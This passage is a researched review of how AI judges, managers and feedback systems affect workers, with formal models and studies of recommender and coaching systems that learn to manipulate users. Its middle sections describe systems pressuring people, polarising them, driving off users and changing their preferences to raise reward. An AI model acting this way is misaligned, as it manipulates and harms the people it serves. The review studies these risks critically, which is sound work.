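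When ChatGPT was the judge, workers wrote longer captions than they did for the human judge (an average of 251 characters against 229) but finished them faster (85 seconds against 94). They also pasted in text about twice as often (20.1% of captions against 10.4%), which suggests that more of them were getting help from a chatbot. Pasting accounts for the difference in time but not in length.

It is less clear that quality fell. ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption. ChatGPT gave lower marks to the captions written for ChatGPT (6.05 out of 9, against 6.32 for those written for a human), while the students slightly preferred them (5.07 against 4.97). Both sets of grades favored the captions written for a human only when Almog and colleagues compared captions of the same length. Both ChatGPT and the students liked longer captions, so this comparison removes one advantage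 of the captions written for ChatGPT, their length. Those captions would disappoint an employer who wants polished sentences, though perhaps not one who mainly wants detail.

Workers also said that a high score from a human would make them happier than one from ChatGPT (4.41 versus 4.09 on a five-point scale), regardless of the money. The gap is small, but it fits the idea that people write partly to please a reader.

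### Lower pay and criticism from a machine

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft for *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*. They gave 382 players three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe, which takes several steps that players can approach in different ways. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as a beginner (no pay), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents).

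Some players had a human manager who was very good at the game. Others were managed by a human with advice from an AI, by an AI that applied rules about how quickly players progressed, or by a second AI trained on online workers' ratings of gameplay videos. Both AIs had learned from or been fitted to human ratings, and neither adjusted its ratings to keep players motivated.

Human managers paid an average of 29 cents per attempt and the rule-based AI paid 18, about 40% less. Players under this AI did not rate their treatment as less fair and showed no clear loss of motivation. Under the second AI, which paid 11 cents, both fairness ratings and motivation fell.

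Dong and colleagues attribute the first result to a muted emotional response. Players with human managers felt unfairly treated when their rating was lower than their own assessment of their skill, and well treated when it was higher. This link was weaker under the rule-based AI. The researchers suggest that people see less disrespect in a low rating from an impersonal system. However, they inferred the muted response from the fairness ratings and did not measure emotions directly.

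The ratings suggest a simpler explanation. The rule-based AI rated 88% of attempts intermediate, and 61% of players had described themselves that way. It was not clearly more likely than a human manager to rate people below their own assessment, but it was much less likely to rate them above it. Human managers rated 46% of attempts advanced, although only 31% of players considered themselves advanced. The AI therefore saved money mostly by being less generous than human managers, and players, who couldn't talk to each other, had no obvious way of knowing that a human would have paid more. Players minded the second AI's ratings, which were often below their own assessments.

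The finding that the rule-based AI didn't reduce motivation is also weaker than it sounds. Motivation fell by an estimated 0.07 under that AI, with a margin of error from a drop of 0.20 to a gain of 0.05. That range includes the 0.14 drop under the second AI, which the researchers count as a real loss, so the experiment can't rule out that the rule-based AI reduced motivation as much as the second one did.

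In *Shame or Anger? (2026)*, 265 employees in China read about a fictional colleague who had failed to meet expectations and was criticized by either a manager or an AI evaluation system. They then rated how the colleague would feel. They expected more shame after the manager's criticism (3.57 against 2.88 on a five-point scale) and slightly more anger after the AI's (2.25 against 2.05). The paper reports nearly equal effect sizes for the two emotions, but its averages and spreads imply a Cohen's d of about 0.9 for shame and only 0.3 for anger, so the main difference is that employees expected the AI's criticism to cause less shame.

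The same paper includes a survey of 659 employees at nine companies. Those who reported more criticism from AI also reported more anger and more efforts to avoid demanding work, while criticism from managers was associated with shame and efforts to improve. But anger and avoidance correlated at 0.88, about as high as the reliability of the questionnaires allows. Feelings and behavior are rarely so closely linked, so the questions may not have distinguished well between them.

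Less shame could help people use criticism, but it may also make the criticism easier to ignore. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) showed 192 Hungarian employees the same performance review and varied only how their imaginary supervisor had produced it. Employees told that the supervisor had written it expected to be more motivated afterwards than those told that the supervisor had sent an AI's text unchanged (4.79 against 3.66 on a seven-point scale), and were more willing to correct their mistakes (6.02 against 4.43). A review that the supervisor had written and then polished with AI did about as well as one written without AI.

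These employees may have been judging the supervisor for not making the effort to write to them, rather than expressing a dislike of AI. They were also predicting their reactions to an imaginary review, and the slider experiment shows how much people's predictions can differ from their actual effort.

Much of the disagreement among these experiments probably comes from differences in what the machine had to judge. An algorithm can count sliders or track steps toward a pickaxe about as well as a person can, and people may even expect it to be fairer. Deng, Lu and colleagues found in *The power of precision* that algorithmic monitoring can make employees see their organization as fairer. But people doubt that a machine can recognize moving writing, and Abel and colleagues found that volunteers still rated AI judges as less fair a week later, even after a good result. The person's relationship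 with the judge matters too, because people feel less shame and resentment when a machine judges them but also have less reason to want to impress it.

### Monitoring and prompts in real jobs

These experiments lasted from a few minutes to a little over an hour, except for the follow-up with the food bank volunteers. Research on electronic monitoring covers longer periods, although in many of these jobs software collects the data and a human manager acts on it. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples and found essentially no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01). Monitored employees were slightly more stressed (0.11), slightly less satisfied with their jobs (−0.10) and slightly more likely to break rules or waste the company's resources (0.09).

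A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between employees. This correlation is an average across kinds of monitoring with different effects, and Siegel and colleagues found signs that performance targets and feedback make the effects on workers worse. They think laboratory experiments probably understate the effects in real jobs. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) also found no consistent gain in performance.

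An average effect of zero can also include gains for some workers and losses for others. In a large randomized experiment with sales workers, *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* found that feedback from an AI supervisor made the lowest-ranked workers more productive and the highest-ranked workers less productive. The top workers' productivity fell mostly because they became less efficient at engaging customers.

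In *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data*, Bernstein and Li (2026) studied mechanics at an American gas utility. Sensors in the mechanics' trucks, computers and handheld devices already tracked how they spent their time, but only supervisors could see the results. The researchers gave mechanics at four work centers access to their own and their teammates' data, and compared them with mechanics at seven other centers.

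Time that the company classed as nonproductive fell by 11%, but time spent on work that brings in revenue did not clearly rise. Mechanics mostly talked about not wanting to stand out for wasting time, and one said the data led people to "conform, not excel". The effect was larger for those with little intrinsic motivation. The result resembles the earlier findings on pressure, although no AI managed these mechanics.

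In 2017 the *New York Times* reporter Noam Scheiber described how Uber kept its drivers working. When drivers tried to log off, the app displayed a message that they were close to an arbitrary earnings target, such as $330. It also offered them the next ride before the current one had ended and awarded badges for qualities such as excellent service and entertaining conversation. Some male managers texted drivers under women's names because more drivers responded that way.

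The use of false names is hidden from drivers, and few would endorse it. The earnings target is open, but it exploits people's reluctance to stop just short of a goal, even one that somebody else made up. People at the company designed both tactics. According to People Matters, a trade publication, University of Cambridge researchers found that algorithmic oversight and customer ratings caused persistent anxiety among food delivery and ride-hailing workers.

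### Software that reads workers' emotions

Some employers have also tried to measure workers' feelings. By 2019, call centers were using software from Cogito that analyzed how agents spoke. It showed them a coffee cup icon when they sounded tired and a heart when they needed to sound more empathetic. Other products classify facial expressions from a webcam or estimate stress from heart rate and sweat. All of these products infer emotion from something physical, such as pitch, muscle movement or pulse.

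Inferring people's emotions from their faces is unreliable. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on faces in 2019 and found that angry people scowl less than a third of the time on average. People also scowl when they aren't angry, such as when they are concentrating. In 2020 Damien Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial programs on 937 videos of people expressing six basic emotions. The programs identified the right emotion between 48% and 62% of the time, which was worse than human observers overall, and they did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. Newer models probably classify faces better, but even a program that detected every scowl could not determine from the scowl alone whether a worker was angry or concentrating.

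In February 2025 the European Union banned most of these uses at work. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include faces, voices and the way a person types. So a call center may not use voice analysis to track whether its agents are getting angry. It may still analyze customers' voices this way, and it may use software that infers agents' moods from only the words in their emails.

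The Act doesn't count pain or fatigue as emotions, so a system that detects when a driver is falling asleep is legal. The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly and does not let employers justify general stress monitoring or burnout detection as a health measure.

The amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026 left the ban in place. The Act allows AI systems that evaluate workers' performance but classes them as high-risk, and the amendment delayed the rules for these systems until December 2027.

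Article 5(1)(f) restricts only reading emotions, so any limits on provoking them must come from other rules. Uber's prompts would not fall under the ban because they needed no information about how a driver felt. Messages like the diabetes app's would not fall under it either if an employer sent them.

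## Why manipulation can pay for a system rewarded by human behavior

Unlike the AI judges and managers in those experiments, a coaching app or feed can learn from people's reactions, and it may learn to manipulate them if that raises its reward. Whether manipulation would raise the reward is partly a mathematical question, which researchers have studied with simple models of a person and a system that influences her.

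### The person as part of the environment

The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which a system acts on its environment, the environment changes, and the system acts again. Here the environment is a person. On day t she has a state s_t, which includes her mood, motivation, habits and preferences, and the system sends her a message a_t. Her state and the message determine how much she does that day, y_t, and also what her state will be the next day:

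y_t = f(s_t, a_t)

s_(t+1) = g(s_t, a_t)

Chance affects both in reality, but leaving it out doesn't change the argument. If the reward is the amount she does, the system's objective over a horizon of T days is

J = y_1 + y_2 + … + y_T

The function f describes what a message does on the day it arrives, and g describes how it changes the person. A tip that helps her plan her afternoon raises J through f. A message that leaves her afraid of falling behind raises J through g if the fear makes her work more next week.

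The formula for J counts both effects as tasks and has no term that separates them. Her state appears only inside f, so it affects J only through what she does. Twelve tasks add the same amount to J whether the person doing them is well served or frightened.

### When pressure pays

Suppose a person starts out motivated to do 10 tasks a day. An informative message adds 2 tasks that day. A pressuring message adds 5, but from the next day on it lowers her motivation by 1 task a day, though never below 0. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in much of the research on crowding out.

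With an informative message every day she does 12 tasks a day, or 12T over T days. With a pressuring message every day she does 15 on the first day, 14 on the second, and so on. Without the decline the total would be 15T. The decline takes away 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1) tasks, which adds up to T(T − 1)/2, so the total is

15T − T(T − 1)/2

This holds until day 11, when her motivation reaches 0. From then on she does 5 tasks a day, all because of the pressure.

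| Days counted | Tasks under constant pressure | Tasks under constant information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 42 | 36 |
| 6 | 75 | 72 |
| 7 | 84 | 84 |
| 11 | 110 | 132 |
| 30 | 205 | 360 |

Pressure produces more tasks in total than information over periods of up to six days, the same number over seven, and fewer over longer periods. But a system scored one day at a time doesn't compare 30-day totals. On any given day, however motivated she is, pressure brings 3 more tasks than information does. The system therefore pressures her every day and ends the month with 205 tasks instead of 360.

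A system that plans all 30 days can get slightly more tasks from her than one that informs her every day. Pressing her adds 3 tasks today and loses 1 task on each remaining day, so it raises the total when fewer than three days remain after today. The best plan is to inform her for 27 days and press her for the last three, for a total of 324 + 15 + 14 + 13 = 366 tasks. Starting to press her a day earlier gives the same total. She finishes with her motivation down to 7, but this doesn't affect the system's total because the count has stopped. Any fixed end date, such as the end of a sales quarter or a free trial, creates this incentive.

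If the system instead looks the same number of days ahead every morning, it never reaches a final day. With these numbers, it presses her every day if it looks two or fewer days ahead, and informs her every day if it looks four or more days ahead.

Even a long planning horizon protects a worker from pressure only if she has motivation to lose. Someone who starts with enough motivation for only 2 tasks a day does 153 tasks in 30 days under pressure, compared with 120 in 30 days when given information. A far-sighted system would therefore avoid pressuring people who like the work but pressure those who don't.

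Some messages have the opposite delayed effect, because they build a habit or a dependence. Suppose a message plays on the first person's fear of falling behind. It adds nothing on the first day, but her anxiety then leads her to do one more task each day than the day before, up to a limit of 20 a day. A system scored one day at a time would never send this message, because an informative one adds 2 tasks immediately. Over five days the two messages tie at 60 tasks. Over 30 days the anxious person does 545 tasks and the informed one 360, so the longer horizon favors manipulation in this example.

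Crowding out therefore restrains an optimizer only if the damage lowers the measured quantity within the period the system optimizes over. A count of tasks doesn't show that the person's work has become careless or that she sleeps badly. If the reward is the average output of active users, it may even rise when the most worn-out people quit.

### Changing what people want, and who stays

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies this kind of argument to news feeds. It adds a hidden variable for the opinions and interests behind people's clicks. In its example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice follows politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical data on them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal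 politics.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's causal diagram, a recommendation can lead to clicks by two routes. It can match what a person already likes, or it can change what she likes, which leads to clicks later. They call the second route user tampering. A system can learn user tampering if changing people's interests would raise its expected reward. They say that a system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations didn't affect people's interests.

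A recommender that manipulates its users changes the person who clicks, but the clicks are real and the reward function scores them as its designers intended. This differs from a system that corrupts how its own reward is calculated. Several proposed remedies for that corruption assume that people's hidden preferences leave no trace in the system's data, but a recommender needs those traces to learn.

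Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a small simulation in which a system made 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A moderate left-wing user, for instance, started with a 30% chance of clicking a left-wing article, 25% for a centrist one and 10% for a right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. The researchers trained the system with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

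With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. It then switched to left-wing articles, which they clicked on more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom the system could not polarize, got articles they already liked, which suggests that the system showed the other users opposing articles because of the effect on those users.

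The researchers had built the polarization into their simulated users, so the simulation shows what this kind of training can find if people react that way, but not whether real readers do. The gain was also modest. A crude policy that recommended sources at random for the first third and then stuck with the most successful one earned a similar reward, perhaps partly because its random phase polarized some users by accident. Q-learning still arrived at the tampering policy each time the researchers retrained it. A method that searches for the highest reward can learn to manipulate people even when manipulation earns only slightly more.

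A system can also gain by changing who its users are. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, by making its users more predictable, or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

Researchers simulated a news site where seeing an article at the top of the page always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. This could happen under ordinary training because the researchers had built both effects into the simulation. But the user base and its interests shifted faster when they trained 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate with copies of the most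 accurate. The remaining users' interests also changed more overall, though on a dashboard the result would look like a more accurate recommender.

### Using a weakness that is already there

Manipulation can increase a system's reward even if the person never changes. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a platform that tries to benefit its users but can measure only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because it is empty, although the guest was hoping to stop eating them.

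Their user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. To the reflective side, each post or video is worth v on average, while the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective side wants another. There is also a probability p that the item catches the impulsive side, in which case she moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The average number of items she gets through in a session is

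1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and her average net benefit, as her reflective side judges it, is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part comes from the items she wanted and the second from those she watched because she couldn't stop.

Let v be 2 and W be 1. If q is 0.9 and p is 0, she watches 10 items and gets a benefit of 10. The platform can double her session to 20 items by offering content that interests her for longer, which raises q to 0.95 and her benefit to 20. It can also double her session by keeping q at 0.9 and raising p to about 0.91, but then her benefit is 0. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which of these it has done.

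As content becomes more moreish, the platform sees engagement rise steadily until the user is better off not opening the app. She then quits without warning, and engagement collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves her with no net benefit. In another version of their model, more moreish content is also more enjoyable. Moderate moreishness can then make her better off, but maximizing engagement still reduces her benefit to zero.

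Zero is a floor here only because the model assumes that people correctly judge, before each visit, how much they get out of the platform. Someone who overestimates this benefit would keep coming back even when visits leave them worse off. The model also leaves out habit formation, in which each session makes the next one harder to resist.

### Whose judgment should count

Rewarding a system for what people value instead of what they do doesn't solve the problem if the system can change what people value, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their extension of the Markov decision process, a person's ratings depend on a cognitive state that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can alter that state.

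In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system rewarded with the rating Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, and the converted Bob would want it always to, so no policy is best by the standards of both.

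Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified setting in which a person can change once and never change back. If the changed person gives even slightly higher ratings in the long run than the unchanged person ever would, then changing him is the best policy over a long enough horizon. The system loses reward once, when it changes him, and gains from his higher ratings at every later step.

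A longer horizon also lets a system learn slower kinds of influence, because a system rewarded over five steps cannot learn a plan that takes ten. But a short horizon leaves out harms that appear later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but disappoints the reader, who then trusts the next headline less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem.

Carroll and colleagues also compare eight objectives that differ in which version of the person does the judging.

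| Objective | Who judges the system's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | It pays to turn her into someone who is easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | The system can win over its judge, even within a single step |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | She can't change her mind, and the system may still push her into a life she comes to dislike |
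| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | The system can't help her outgrow her usual judgment, and harmful influence remains possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but only among policies that leave her development unchanged | Often the only such policy is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan useful long-term help |
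| Privileged reward | One version of her preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push her away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of her that the system could bring about | If those versions disagree enough, only doing nothing passes |

The initial reward objective, which counts only the wishes a person starts with, fails in a less obvious way than the others. Suppose Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. The system still has an incentive to change him, even though it ignores the wishes he develops later, because the change is a side effect of getting him what he first wanted.

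The last objective in the table, the most cautious, permits influence only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system at all. The only policy that meets this condition for Bob is to leave him alone. The condition would also rule out much therapy and teaching, because people often object at first to changes they are later glad of.

Small invented examples like Bob and Derek show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose judgment counts. Still, the examples complicate any definition of manipulation that depends on what a person would endorse. Bob, once converted, endorses what happened to him, so asking users afterwards whether they are happy with a system's influence is a weak test.

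### How far ahead companies look

In the worked example, the loss from pressure overtook the gain after a week. Real losses can take much longer to appear, while many business experiments run for only days or weeks, according to *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The study divided almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora into groups that were given different numbers of ads, and kept each person in the same group for 21 months. The group with the most ads was due to hear at least twice as many as the group with the fewest. More ads reduced listening, and the long-run effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, which followed more than seven million users for 18 months. The effect on listening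 took over a year to level off.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a way Google found to measure how ads change the people who see them. The researchers showed two groups of users different ads for a period, usually about three months, and then showed both groups the same ads. Any difference in how often the groups then clicked must have come from the effect of the earlier ads on them. In the formal model's terms, this isolates g from f. To track the change as it happened, the researchers also compared people who had seen the new ads for weeks with people who saw them for only a day.

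Low-quality ads taught people to ignore ads, and good ones made people more willing to click. On smartphones, the long-term effect was strong enough that Google cut the number of search ads by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They conclude that more ads might bring in more money in short tests, but not in the long run.

Notifications are closer to the messages of a coaching app. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's data scientists, describes an experiment in which some Facebook users got only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. They used Facebook less at first, but after a year they were using it more than people who got the usual number. A team at Twitter designed a system to account for such delayed effects. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) explains that a system that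 ignores the future will always send a notification, because any harm comes later. In a live test, a policy that estimated long-term value sent significantly fewer notifications than Twitter's existing rules, with no loss of engagement.

In experiments at Google, Facebook and Twitter, optimizing for longer-term results favored sending people fewer ads or notifications. But ads and notifications mostly annoy people, and annoyed people eventually use a product less, which lowers the metric the company tracks. None of these experiments tested messages that make people more dependent, which a longer horizon would favor sending more often. Companies also have an obvious reason to publish the cases in which treating users better was profitable.

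Slow damage isn't universal either. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) describes a nine-year field experiment in which Facebook kept a random group of users free of ads. Among 53,083 people, those who saw ads and those who didn't placed about the same value on Facebook. Facebook's ads may bother people less than expected, or benefits such as discovering products may offset the annoyance.

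### From an incentive to a learned behavior

A system with an incentive to manipulate will not necessarily learn to do it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "revealed" if the training method would find the rewarded behavior given enough data and capacity, and "hidden" otherwise. They call it "pursued" if the system actually behaves that way.

Researchers demonstrated the difference with a game in which cooperating loses half a point now and earns one point in the next round. A learner trained only on its score in the current round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the learners almost never did. The researchers then trained populations of learners, periodically replacing the worst performers in each with copies of the best. Many populations learned to cooperate, although each learner was still trained only on the current round. Learners that happened to cooperate had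 collected the delayed points, so selection favored them.

Companies may do something similar without intending to. A team might train a feed on next-day clicks, try several versions, and keep the one that retains the most users after three months. Although the training covers only the next day, this selection rewards whatever retains users over three months, including any dependence that has built up by then.

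Even after an incentive to manipulate is revealed, a system can manipulate people only if it has a message that works. The app for diabetes patients could send only texts its researchers had written. A chatbot can write almost anything, so it is much more likely to have a manipulative message available, though that message still has to work on real people.

The system must also try the message often enough to learn from it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign against late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made some users more likely to see videos of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. In the week of the campaign, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

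Luo and colleagues think that the platform's algorithm had been showing some users too little celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them any, it had hardly any data to correct this. The campaign supplied the data, and the algorithm then recommended more celebrity videos. The reminders were honest, so this isn't a case of learned manipulation. But it suggests that an algorithm can miss a profitable option for a long time until somebody makes it try that option, and it could miss a manipulative option in the same way.

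Finally, the effect has to stand out from ordinary variation in people's behavior. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, the extra shifts in users appeared only with recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weak systems don't learn to exploit the effect.

Delay makes an effect harder to detect. In the worked example, pressure adds 3 tasks today and subtracts 1 on each later day. The amount of data needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so if all days are equally noisy, detecting the loss on any one later day takes about nine times as many observations as detecting the gain. The losses add up, but by then the person has received other messages, and it is hard to tell which one caused them. A system will therefore usually learn that pressure raises the number of tasks today long before it has enough data to learn that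 pressure lowers it later. For the same reason, a system is more likely to discover a guilt trip that works within minutes than a dependence that takes months to build.

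## What systems built to change people's behavior have learned to do

The diabetes app could send a flattering message, sent each of its messages often enough to learn from the results, and measured those results the next day. It could therefore have learned to influence patients' feelings if that got them walking. Researchers have since given a similar algorithm a different list of messages, trained algorithms to steer people in simple games for money, and told chatbots to pursue a hidden goal while giving advice.

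### What the walking app learned

The app refitted a linear regression each day. This kind of model predicts a number by multiplying each input, such as age or yesterday's walking, by a weight and adding the results. The regression included interactions, so the weight of one input could depend on the value of another. For example, praise could have a larger weight after an idle day than after an active one.

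The lottery that picked each day's message used Boltzmann sampling. In the standard form of this method, the probability of choosing option j is

P(j) = e^(r_j/T) / (e^(r_1/T) + e^(r_2/T) + e^(r_3/T) + e^(r_4/T))

For each option j, the regression predicts r_j, the ratio of the next day's walking to the last day's. T is a setting called the temperature. The four probabilities are nearly equal when T is high, but the option with the highest prediction becomes almost certain as T gets low. Yom-Tov and colleagues set T to 5. Suppose the regression predicts that comparing a patient with others will double her walking and that the other three options will leave it unchanged. She then has a 29% chance of getting the comparison and about a 24% chance of getting each of the others. The learned policy stayed close to a random draw unless the predictions were far apart.

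Patients' walking increased most on the day after they were told that they were beating their imaginary group. On average, it fell after criticism and after praise for keeping to the plan. The two kinds of praise make the most useful comparison because only their middle sentence differed. Both began with the patient's progress toward her weekly goal and ended with "Keep up the good work". In the first three months, whenever the hand-written policy called for praise, it chose one of the two kinds at random, with equal probability.

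The other messages could be false too. The app could tell a patient who had fallen behind that she was keeping to her plan, or tell one who had already met her goal that she needed to exercise to reach it. But patients could catch those errors, since they knew their plans and the praise included their progress as a percentage. The claim about the group may have worked better partly because patients couldn't check it, though the trial didn't test that.

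The comparison had a weaker effect when patients got it day after day. Patients tended to walk more when criticism was followed by praise for keeping to the plan. These are only correlations, because the policy chose most of these sequences depending on how the patient was doing. The app could make some use of them because it tracked how long ago it had sent each message. But its planning horizon was one day, so it could not criticize a patient today in order to make tomorrow's praise more effective.

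The trial is evidence that a false comparison can get people to walk. But Yom-Tov and colleagues don't report in the text how often the learned policy sent each message, so the trial isn't evidence that the algorithm learned to send that comparison more often.

The researchers also sorted patients into three clusters by how their walking changed after each message. Four patients reacted badly to every message, nine reacted weakly, and five reacted well, especially to praise. (These add up to 18, but the researchers report clustering 22.) Four of the five who reacted well were men, and six of the nine who reacted weakly were women. With so few patients, some would seem to dislike every message by chance alone, and a method set to produce three clusters will do so whether or not the patients form three distinct groups.

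If the four did dislike the messages, the app had little ability to adapt. It used one regression for everyone, with no term for the individual patient, so it could learn about each patient only through age, gender, recent walking and recent messages. The lottery was also set to keep sending every kind of message. A human coach who noticed that a patient walked less after every text would probably stop sending them.

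Over the whole trial, the daily trend in walking was +0.012 under the learned policy, −0.001 under the hand-written one, and −0.004 in the control group, whose seven patients got the same reminder every week. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives two different units for the trend. If it is in minutes of walking a day, as in the results table, patients would be walking about one minute more per day after 90 days under the learned policy. If it is a fraction of the patient's target, as in the text, their walking would have increased by more than the full target.

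The trend under the hand-written policy is also so uncertain that it differs from the learned policy's trend by only about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2. The learned policy differs more clearly from the control group, but control patients got fewer messages as well as different ones, so that difference could come from hearing from the app more often.

The ratio used as the reward also has no value after a day without a recorded walk, and such days must have been common among patients whose plans could call for only three walks a week. Yom-Tov and colleagues don't explain how they scored those days. The regression eventually explained about 43% of the variation in the ratio, but part of that would arise even if the messages had no effect, because the day after an unusually idle one is likely to be more active whatever the app sends.

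Average blood sugar fell more in patients who got the personalized messages, but doctors could change patients' medication and diet during the trial. In a questionnaire at the end, 80% of respondents in the treatment group said the messages had helped them exercise more often, compared with none in the control group. Yet 67% of the control group and only 56% of the treatment group said they had become more active. The patients evidently liked the varied messages better than the fixed reminder, but that doesn't show that the messages made them walk more.

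### A larger trial with approved messages

The DIAMANTE trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, avoided some of these problems. Yom-Tov and other researchers analyzed data from 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups for 24 weeks. The control group got a weekly question about their mood. The random group also got daily texts chosen at random by a computer, and the adaptive group got daily texts chosen from the same list by a learning algorithm.

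The researchers wrote the list in advance, drawing on behavioral science, and had patients comment on it. Each day's text could have two parts, one about the patient's recent walking and one meant to motivate her. The algorithm chose a category for each part or left that part out, and chose one of four times of day to send the text.

It used a method called Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible values for how well each option works. For each choice, it draws one value at random from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with little data has a wide range, so it sometimes has the highest draw and gets tried. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the algorithm settles on the options that seem to get people walking the next day.

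The table shows how often each group got each kind of text.

| Kind of text | Random group | Adaptive group |
|---|---|---|
| **About recent walking** | | |
| Nothing | 19.5% | 6.0% |
| Whether the patient reached her goal | 19.9% | 20.8% |
| Number of steps | 20.5% | 28.1% |
| Whether she walked more or less than a benchmark | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Number of steps with praise or encouragement | 20.4% | 19.5% |
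| **Meant to motivate** | | |
| Nothing | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Benefits of walking | 24.8% | 37.2% |
| Building confidence | 25.6% | 19.3% |
| Places and occasions to walk | 25.2% | 34.2% |

The biggest change was that the algorithm stopped leaving parts out. That fits the Twitter team's argument about notifications, since this algorithm also looked only a day ahead.

The algorithm also changed which texts it sent. If it had replaced silence with equal numbers of the four kinds of text about recent walking, each kind would have made up 23.5% of the total. Plain step counts were above that share, and step counts with a "Great job!" were below it. An even split among the motivational texts would have been about 30% each. The algorithm sent more texts about the benefits of walking, such as less fatigue, and about where to walk, such as a local park. It sent far fewer telling patients they had made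 healthy changes before and could do so again.

An algorithm rewarded for short-term changes in the behavior of people with symptoms of depression shifted toward facts and practical suggestions and away from encouragement. This is good evidence that such systems don't always turn to emotion. A plain number also comes close to what cognitive evaluation theory calls informational feedback, so the messages that seemed to improve behavior the next day were also the kind least likely to crowd out intrinsic motivation.

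This evidence has limits. A step count can make someone proud or ashamed. The shares show only which texts the algorithm predicted would work, and the researchers say they still need to find out which categories had more effect. Most importantly, the texts on the list applied little emotional pressure. "Yesterday, you did not reach your goal" is about as harsh as the published examples get, and none of the texts about recent walking compared the patient with other people. The line about the imaginary group was not among the algorithm's options.

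Over the 24 weeks, walking rose by an estimated 606 steps a day (19%) in the adaptive group, compared with 136 (3.9%) in the control group and 59 (1.6%) in the random group. Random daily texts did no better than the control group's weekly question about mood, which suggests that any benefit came from choosing the texts well and not just from sending them.

However, the adaptive group started lower. On the first day its members walked an average of 2,277 steps, compared with 3,471 in the random group and 3,701 in the control group. The researchers' statistical model puts the starting points closer together, and the differences there could be chance. But by the end of the trial, the same model puts all three groups at nearly the same level:

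| Group | Estimated steps at the start | Estimated steps at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3,197 | 3,803 |
| Random | 3,698 | 3,757 |
| Control | 3,480 | 3,616 |

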